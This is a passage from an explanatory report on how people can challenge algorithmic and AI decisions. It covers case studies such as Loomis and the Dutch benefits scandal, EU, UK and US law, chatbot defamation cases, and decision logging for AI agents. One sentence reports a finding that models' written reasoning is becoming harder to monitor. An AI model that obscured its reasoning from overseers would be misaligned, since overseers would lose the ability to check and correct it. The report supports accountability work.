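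The gap between 93% and 9% does not measure how much evidence would help a challenger who lacks it. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, defendants often settle when their documents look bad, and a strong case may both persuade a judge to order disclosure and win. His coding rule probably also widens the gap. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers made a specific, testable claim and no access if their claim stayed general. This made better-argued cases, which tend to win anyway, more likely to be counted as having evidence.

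Stewart also coded every case alone. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he repeated his earlier judgement about access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that anyone else would agree. The paper's counts also vary slightly. One table has 8 losses with evidence and 10 without, another has 7 and 12, and the case list contains 14 resolved cases without evidence instead of 11. Every count includes only one win without evidence, so the direction of the result holds, but there are so few cases that reclassifying two or three would change the percentage noticeably.

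I would worry more about what counts as a win.

The case list records Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as wins with full evidence, because courts or inquiries eventually found against the operators. The success rate in these data can therefore be high even when harm went uncorrected for years.

Money and legal powers helped people get evidence. Government agencies had at least some evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while private lawyers and people representing themselves had none in 9 of 32.

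### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), one of the challenges lost without evidence, shows that the diagnosis of a failed challenge can depend on which error the person alleges. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the reoffending tool described above, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

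Loomis argued that he couldn't test the scores' accuracy because the developer kept secret how COMPAS weighed the information about him. An expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as his number of arrests. But it ruled that a judge may not treat the score as the deciding factor. Every report that contains a score must also include a warning that the method is secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have questioned its treatment of minority offenders, and that it needs constant monitoring. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-review article, argues that the court failed to protect due process.

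Loomis could have corrected a wrong arrest count. He could also give reasons to think the tool gave arrests too much weight, but he had no way to show that it did. The warnings may make judges more cautious about every score, but they don't help judges tell whether a particular score is wrong. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, so even proving a mistake in the score might not have changed the sentence.

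Stewart writes that the court upheld the tool because Loomis could not verify his score, but the court's reasoning was nearly the opposite. Stewart's coding notes list individual risk scores as an example of partial access, so this case arguably belongs among the losses with evidence.

### How organisations push back

Some of these failures are oversights, but organisations also create obstacles after someone complains. In the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, organisations defended the algorithm as the right choice in 20 and withheld information in 16. The Houston school district, for instance, scored teachers with a formula that it treated as proprietary, which left the teachers with reasons but no evidence. Arkansas argued that people whose home care it had cut could not go to court until they had finished the agency's own appeals. Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot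 "is a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". Both arguments failed, but the complainants had to spend time and effort defeating them.

People harmed by a system took part in 26 of the disputes but acted alone in only two. In one, the person won compensation from Air Canada. In the other, the person sued McDonald's over recordings of customers' voices and later agreed to a dismissal. In the other 24, they had help from campaign groups, unions, professional bodies or regulators.

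Organisations abandoned the system in 16 disputes, but people received compensation or recovered what they had lost in only seven. Dropping a faulty algorithm protects future applicants but does not undo the harm to earlier ones.

Thirteen disputes ended in the year they began, and 16 or 17 were still running in 2026, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. In 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, the exam results that decide university places in England, and the government reversed the decision within days. The harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and teachers' assessments offered a ready alternative. But three of the 13 disputes that ended within the year had only a symbolic outcome or none.

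The longest dispute, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in 2012, when people on Medicaid in Idaho sued over the formula that set their care budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest cuts. Under a settlement in 2017, the state agreed to replace the formula and improve appeals. In March 2025 a court held the responsible department in contempt for its delays and appointed an outside official to supervise it. The department had still not finished the changes in 2026.

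Stewart lists the same case as a win in 2016 with full evidence, while Pi and colleagues list it as unfinished after 14 years. Both descriptions are fair, because the plaintiffs had overcome the barriers of evidence and law but were still waiting for the remedy. A diagnosis that stopped at the court's decision would have missed the failure that mattered most to them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

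The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority, investigated how the tax office ran it. From 2013 to 2019, the tax office wrongly ordered parents to repay the money, according to Pi and colleagues. Many families faced debts of tens of thousands of euros after making small mistakes or none.

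A software risk model scored applications to help officials decide which to check. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model had used applicants' nationality as an indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. The model was not the only cause, because officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to parents who used them.

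The first failure was the lack of reasons. Parents received letters that stopped their benefit or demanded money back, often without saying what the parents had done wrong, and nobody told them that a model had marked them as a risk. The tax office also kept a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, including some of these parents, as DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports. Personal details on the list were often wrong, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), but people who didn't know they were on it couldn't correct them.

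Parents who did get reasons lacked the evidence to challenge them. The office asked for more documents without saying which were missing, and some parents who requested their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

Parents could object to the tax office and then go to court, but the office had often already stopped their payments, so families had to cover the whole childcare bill while they waited for an answer.

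In court, parents faced a rule that anyone who could not account for part of the cost lost the entire benefit. Suppose a family received €10,000 towards childcare costing €12,000 and could prove that it had paid all but €500 of the bill. It would have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. The courts had a clear legal standard and parents lost because of it, so this was not a case of a forum without standards. Better evidence would have helped a family whose papers the office had overlooked, but not one that really had left €500 unpaid.

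Warnings did not bring a quick remedy either. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the office had treated 232 families too harshly and recommended compensation, but the first payments came more than two years later. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Compensation is still under way. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling claims for additional damages completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 a month to make everyone eligible an offer by the end of 2027. Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), state that parents wait 180 days before the foundation takes up their claim.

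The remedy has also produced errors. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), citing an investigation by the newspaper NRC, reports that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, a total of at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for parents whom the tax office had wronged.

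Some of the harm falls outside the benefit decisions. The tax office addressed its demands to parents, so their children never had a decision of their own to appeal. The government had promised to reassess the files of children whom the authorities had removed from affected families, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that this will not happen for now. In December 2026, the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about a new ruling by a court in The Hague that held the State liable for harm to a victim's children (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

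## Which AI decisions the law makes open to challenge

A person can force an organisation to reconsider an AI output only if a law covers that output. Most such laws cover decisions about people, such as loan refusals, and several apply only if no human had a real part in the decision. Few cover what a chatbot tells its user.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

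Article 22 covers a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of decisions with similarly significant effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement. Article 22 therefore covers the loan applicant if the bank's software turned her down and nobody at the bank considered her case.

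Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement has to be meaningful rather than token. Article 22 therefore still covers a decision when an officer signs whatever the software recommends, but an applicant can rarely see how much thought the officer gave it.

The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation breaks the law by making such decisions even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, so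 a benefits claimant's rights can depend on which country she lives in.

The applicant makes her request to the organisation, which normally has a month to respond. If it refuses or ignores her, she can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. Article 22 gives her a right to contest the decision but doesn't specify what she must prove to win, or to what standard.

### Two rulings on credit scores

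Banks often buy credit scores from another company, which can leave an applicant with nobody to question. A German applicant who was refused a loan because of a poor score asked the credit bureau, SCHUFA, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would owe no explanation because the decision was the bank's, and the bank would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

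The ruling lets applicants challenge the bureau as well as the bank. But a bank that weighs the score alongside income and account history can still argue that it did not draw strongly on the score, and the applicant would need to know the bank's procedure to rebut that argument.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. For the loan applicant, a useful explanation might be that the software would have accepted her with debt payments of 39% instead of 46%, because she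 would then know to check the list of loans.

Under the ruling, a company also can't refuse to answer simply by claiming trade secrecy. It has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

### The fine on Uber

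In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The European Data Protection Board published a summary of the case on 8 October, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The Uber case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted them to the French regulator, but the case went to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. When Uber's systems flagged possible fraud or a driver's customer reviews were too low, the systems temporarily deactivated the driver's account. If the reviews stayed low, the systems deactivated it permanently. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

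The authority found that Uber had made these decisions entirely by automated means, which broke the prohibition in Article 22, and that it had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped both violations. It has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final judgment.

The appeal could matter well beyond Uber if the outcome depends on how much human involvement is enough. Dutch judges have disagreed about this before. In a separate case over drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud, an Amsterdam court accepted in 2021 that staff had played a real part in deactivating their accounts, but in 2023 the court of appeal found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

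The fine came eight years after the earliest incidents, and the money goes to the Dutch state. A driver who wants compensation for lost earnings has to claim it separately.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The loan applicant's position is weaker if an officer really considered her case, because the decision was then not solely automated. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The article does not require the decision to be based solely on the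 system's output. It covers the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring, CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

Unlike Article 22, Article 86 includes no right to human intervention or to contest the decision. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, its practical effect is likely to be limited for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, which campaigned for the right, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the bank would have to give the applicant the 46% figure and the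 loans it was based on. Deployers who don't accept that reading might treat "the model assessed your affordability" as a sufficient explanation.

The date the right began to apply is easy to get wrong because the EU has postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

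Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

But the postponement delayed much of what would make the right usable. The AI Act's requirement that deployers tell people they are subject to a high-risk system now applies only from December 2027, as do the duties to keep logs. Until then, an applicant can demand an explanation of the system's role, but the act doesn't oblige the bank to disclose that it used one.

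A deployer could also argue that it owes no explanation yet, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is itself among the postponed provisions. For high-risk systems already in use before the new date, the amended act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could exempt a bank that installed its software in 2025 from Article 86 for as long as it makes no significant design changes. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply.

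The delay and the exemption probably do not apply to the right to an explanation in Article 86. The regulation's preamble justifies both on the grounds that providers need time to meet technical requirements, and explaining a single decision does not depend on those requirements. Legislators also amended articles on either side of Article 86 without changing it. A court may still have to settle the point, and until then an applicant would be wise to cite the GDPR as well.

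### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 could change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, separate from those to the AI Act. The proposal would replace Article 22's prohibition with a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, so a lender could automate refusals without having to show why it couldn't use staff.

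The change would keep the safeguards, so the applicant could still ask for a human and contest the result. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, still objected to replacing a prohibition with a list of permissions. Under a prohibition, a regulator can challenge whether a practice like Uber's should exist at all. A list of permissions would leave more of the burden on individuals to notice a decision and object to it.

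The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have had doubts as well. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text circulating early in 2026 had apparently dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Council and Parliament must agree on one text before the law can change, so the original Article 22 still applies.

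### Britain's permissive version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now make a significant automated decision on most lawful grounds, not just under the three earlier exceptions, as long as it provides safeguards. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

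The safeguards are close to the European ones. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts the regulators' interpretation into the statute.

A refused applicant in London can therefore ask for much the same things as one in Paris. The main difference is that a British regulator has little to object to if a lender automates all its refusals but offers a proper review, even if few applicants ask for one.

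### The United States

Americans have no general federal right to contest an automated decision, but they have older rights in particular fields, and credit is the best covered. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons, or tell her she can ask for them, normally within 30 days. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute a wrong entry in her credit file, and the credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. She could use these laws to get the closed loan removed, but neither requires the bank to reconsider her application.

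Federal agencies have also issued guidance on how such laws apply to AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in 2022 that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its model. In 2023 it added that lenders can't just pick the nearest reason from a standard form. Such guidance explains a legal duty without creating one, so an agency can drop it quickly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025, though the law against job discrimination did not change.

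In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on the government's own AI systems. It gave agencies a year to start offering people affected by "high-impact" AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies can waive this requirement, and citizens generally can't enforce it in court because a memorandum is an instruction to officials.

Two states go further, with rules that start on 1 January 2027. The rules from California's privacy regulator, which the state approved in September 2025, cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. People get a notice before a business uses the technology and can ask how it reached a decision about them. They can also opt out, unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers an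 appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. People can't sue a business that ignores these rules and have to rely on the state authorities to act.

Colorado has a broader trigger. Senate Bill 26-189, signed in May 2026, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, so a decision can be covered even if a human signs off on it. After an adverse outcome, the deployer must give the person certain information, and the person can see and correct the personal data used. They can also obtain meaningful human review "in certain situations" (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The state's first AI act, passed in 2024, never took effect in its original form, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page explains that Senate Bill 26-189 repealed and replaced it.

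Much depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt before the law takes effect. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reported that the draft of 11 August 2026 proposed standards for material influence, disclosure contents and human review. The attorney general's office issued an interim draft on 6 October and took comments until at least 26 October.

One of those comments shows how poor drafting can undermine a right of review. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, describes the problem in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Under a weak rule, an employer could comply by telling a rejected applicant that it considered "employment information". If the rule required the employer to say that its records showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the applicant could check the records or dispute what counted as relevant.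 Thornhill also asked for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending. Colorado may not adopt these proposals.

The following table compares the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | From whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision rests on contract or consent | The organisation that decides, and sometimes the one that supplies the score | May 2018 |
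| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on output from a listed high-risk system, even with a human involved | An explanation | The deployer | August 2026, with doubts over existing systems |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated, with significant effects | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | The organisation that decides | February 2026 |
| US federal credit law | Refusals of credit, automated or not | Specific reasons and correction of the credit file | The lender and the credit bureau | 1970s |
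| California's rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | An explanation, and an opt-out or sometimes an appeal | The business using the technology | January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences the decision | Disclosure, data correction and sometimes human review | The deployer | January 2027 |

### Answers that are not decisions

The student who never applies for financial aid because a chatbot gave her a wrong answer has no rights under any row of that table, because nobody has made a decision about her.

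The SCHUFA ruling might close a small part of the gap. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot whether a named applicant is trustworthy and rejects him because of the reply. The employer has made a decision, and the applicant could argue that the chatbot's provider made one too, because the employer drew strongly on the chatbot's output. But SCHUFA sells scores to lenders, and a court might well treat a general-purpose chatbot differently.

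People who lose money through a wrong answer can sometimes use ordinary consumer or negligence law. The Air Canada customer won that way in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal awarded him about C$800 because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot had told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. His case was unusually easy because he had a screenshot, he could calculate his loss, and the company was answering questions about its own prices. The student would have trouble proving what she would have received, and a general chatbot's terms of use usually include a warning to check its answers.

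New laws on chatbots mostly address other dangers. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which also starts in January 2027, requires operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to an AI, and prepare for conversations about suicide. It bars operators from presenting chatbot outputs as equivalent to licensed professional services. None of the duties the Colorado Attorney General lists would get a wrong answer corrected.

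### False statements about a person

The law offers more recourse when a chatbot's false answer is about an identifiable person. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people ask an organisation to correct or erase what is wrong. In 2024 a task force of European regulators examined ChatGPT and concluded that warning users about possible errors is not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule.

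Errors are harder to correct in a language model than in a credit file, because the model may have no entry to change. In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also filtering out other information about him.

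noyb's second complaint, in Norway in March 2025, was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, and it mixed this invention with correct details about his home town and the number of his children. By the time noyb complained, OpenAI had given ChatGPT the ability to search the web, and the story no longer appeared. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, where Holmen could neither see it nor have it deleted.

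Regulators have differed on whether language models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not store it, so a person can demand correction of a model's outputs but not of the model itself. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious, saying that December that the answer depends on the case. In practice, someone like Holmen needs to know whether the falsehood will come back when another person words the question differently, and he has no good way to check.

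Defamation law offers damages as well as correction, but early results in the United States have favoured the companies. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and other signs that it was unreliable. The journalist did not believe the output and published nothing. The court also found no negligence by OpenAI and no harm to Walters, and it ruled out punitive damages partly because he had never asked for a correction.

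The ruling is weak guidance for cases where somebody believed the answer, and it comes from a state trial court, so it does not bind other courts. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 because Google's AI search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result, the kind of harm Walters could not show.

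Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, also complained to Meta before suing it. Its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and he alleged that it kept repeating false claims for months after his complaint. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The settlement set no legal precedent. Two months later, Starbuck sued Google over similar statements.

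In September 2025, Germany's Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that Campact, a campaign group, was funded with taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as the company's own. It helped Campact that Grok had posted the claim publicly on X, where anyone could see and save it. Most chatbot answers appear only in private conversations, so the people they concern may never learn of them. Anyone who does find a false claim about themselves should keep a dated copy with the question that produced it, and ask the company in writing for a correction before doing anything else. The company then can't easily claim that it didn't know, and in Georgia at least, a claimant who doesn't ask can lose punitive damages.

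## What to record: logging and observability

A screenshot can prove what a chatbot told someone, but not what information the system had received. Only the organisation that runs the system can record that, and it has to do so when the system answers, because by the time anyone complains, staff may have updated the customer's file, engineers may have rewritten the model's instructions, and the provider may have replaced the model.

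Many companies store this information, but in scattered places. tianpan.co's *The Contestability Gap*, a blog post for software engineers, describes an AI agent that refuses a customer's refund request. The agent's steps go to a monitoring tool that only engineers use. The input is in one data store and the refund policy in another, and the model version is recorded only as a label on the software release. To find out three weeks later why the agent refused, someone has to join four logs, and can do so only if none has expired. Support staff have only the chat transcript. The post recommends a separate, lasting record for every decision that could affect someone's interests, with a reference number the customer can quote.

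### A record of one refused refund

Suppose an online shop refunds unwanted goods within 30 days of delivery. A customer orders a €180 coat on 1 March, receives it on 9 March and asks for her money back on 5 April, 27 days after delivery. The shop's AI agent looks up the order, but the courier hasn't uploaded the delivery date yet. The agent counts from the order date instead, gets 35 days and refuses. The shop's record of this invented case might look like this:

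| What the shop stores | Sample contents | Objection it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number and time | R-20417, 5 April 2026, 14:02 | "I asked before the deadline." |
| Input as the model received it | The shop's instructions, the whole conversation, the order date, no delivery date | "I told you the parcel came late." |
| Retrieved documents | Refund policy, version 7, full text | "You used an old policy." |
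| Tool calls and results | Order lookup at 14:01, delivery date blank | "The coat arrived on 9 March." |
| Model and prompt versions | Exact model version, version 31 of the instructions | "You refunded someone in my position last month." |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7 (a setting for randomness), random seed 4192 | "I asked twice and got two answers." |
| Rules, thresholds and values | Limit 30 days, counted 35; abuse score 0.41, refusal only above 0.70 | "You took me for a fraudster." |
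| Output | The model's full output and the message the customer received | "That isn't what you told me." |
| Human review | Support worker 118 saw the agent's summary, opened no other file and confirmed after 20 seconds | "Nobody looked at my case." |

Here the tool result explains the mistake. The model subtracted correctly but started from the wrong date. Suppose the courier uploads the delivery date on 6 April and the customer complains in December. A reviewer who opens the order will see a delivery date of 9 March and won't know why the agent counted 35 days. The customer will probably get her refund, but the shop won't learn that its agent uses the order date whenever the delivery date is blank, and the agent will keep refusing other customers. The record therefore needs a copy of the input, because a link would lead to the corrected order.

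*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) lists kinds of argument that a person might use against an AI decision, and the list can be used to check a record for gaps. The customer alleges a factual error if she says the coat arrived on 9 March. She could also argue that the shop misapplied its own rule, because an order date doesn't count as a delivery date. A reviewer needs only her own record to check either argument. If she argues that the shop refunded someone in the same situation, the reviewer has to search other customers' records, which works only if the shop stores the same fields in the same form every time. If she argues that a 30-day limit is unfair, the record can show that the shop applied that limit but can't settle whether it is fair.

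Ordinary logs are most likely to leave out the human review. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. Many serious failures come from breakdowns between the two, such as confusion over who was supposed to check what. In the refund case, an entry reading "confirmed by worker 118" would look like a proper check, but the entry in the table shows that the worker never saw the order. This can also affect the customer's rights in Europe, because the protections in Article 22 of the GDPR depend on whether human involvement was meaningful. Timing employees to the second is intrusive, though, and 20 seconds may be plenty for an easy case. A record of what the worker could see and change is usually better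 evidence than how long they took.

The shop could also store any reasoning the model wrote before it answered. However, models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of how they reach their outputs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### Following an agent's steps

The refund agent needed only a few steps, but other agents take hundreds, and some hand work to further agents. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also uses a refund agent as its example, recommend logging the whole sequence. For each step that means the input the software assembled for the model, the model's output, the action the software extracted from it, the tool call and its result, any checks or retries, and what the agent stored for later. In a trace, each step produces a "span", a timed entry with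 its own identifier, the identifier of the step that started it, and a trace number common to the whole task. A simplified trace of the refund might contain six spans:

| Span | Started by | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Refund agent takes the request | Refusal |
| B | A | Model call | Requests the order details |
| C | A | Order lookup | Delivery date blank |
| D | A | Abuse-check agent | Score of 0.41 |
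| E | D | Model call | Rates the customer's past returns |
| F | A | Model call | Counts 35 days and refuses |

An investigator would check the date in span C and follow the abuse score from D to E to see which past returns the second agent had counted. If another company runs the abuse check, the investigator can't trace the score beyond D unless both companies attach the same trace number to their entries.

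Companies can link their entries more easily if they use the same format. The main attempt at a shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools already use. The database company Greptime (2026) explains that OpenTelemetry's older conventions had spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* now covers calls to a model and names each span after the operation and the model requested. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. The spans also have fields for the agent's name and identifier, the length of the call and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

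The official status of these conventions is still "Development", and TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, noted that they had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Field names may still change, so a company that wants to compare a decision from 2026 with one from 2028 should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

Missing text is a bigger problem for anyone contesting an output. Greptime's example for OpenAI models records prompts and answers only if the developer switches that on. Making this optional is sensible because users may type in sensitive information, which is partly why an earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required tools that capture text to let developers turn capture off. If the shop left text capture off, though, its trace could show that the model ran at 14:01 for two seconds and read 1,900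 tokens, but not that the delivery date was missing.

An agent's identifier also names only a piece of software. To show who is accountable for an action, the deployer has to record whom the agent was acting for, which permission it used, who granted that permission and what limits applied. The shop's entry might read "refund agent, version 12, may decide refunds up to €200, authorised by the head of customer service on 3 February". The €180 refusal was within that limit, so the customer is contesting a decision that a named manager allowed the software to make. If the agent had exceeded its limit, the next question would be why the order system had let it. Agents also need their own accounts. If the refund agent signs in with the support team's shared password, the order system's log will attribute its actions to the team. These entries don't decide who is legally liable, but they make it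 harder for a company to claim, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The obvious way to check a disputed output is to run the request again, and Landau and colleagues insist that the system should give the same answer. That is easy with a fixed rule like Robodebt's income averaging, but a language model may give a different answer even if the customer's file hasn't changed.

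One cause is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Hydari and Iqbal give two short commands that a refund agent might produce, one to look up an order and one to pass the dispute to a human. The commands differ by only a few tokens, so an unlucky draw can change which one the agent issues.

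The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four possible tokens, the most likely one has a 64% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. A reviewer who reruns a request at a different temperature is therefore testing a system that behaves differently from the original.

The draws come from a formula that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same "seed". Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.60 and "escalate" 0.40, and the software chooses "refuse" whenever the number drawn is below 0.60. If the draw is 0.59, the agent refuses. A rerun with the same seed draws 0.59 again, so the agent refuses again. But if the model's probability for "refuse" falls to 0.58 on the rerun, the same draw produces "escalate".

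Such slips happen because computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives this example and traces most of the variation between answers to identical requests to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server was.

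Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further from there. Both birthplaces are correct, so this difference was harmless, but a similar variation in a refund agent's output might change whether it refuses a request or escalates it.

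*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities on several models and types of chip. The variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. So a rerun is least dependable when the model gave two actions similar probabilities, which is also when the customer has most reason to want one.

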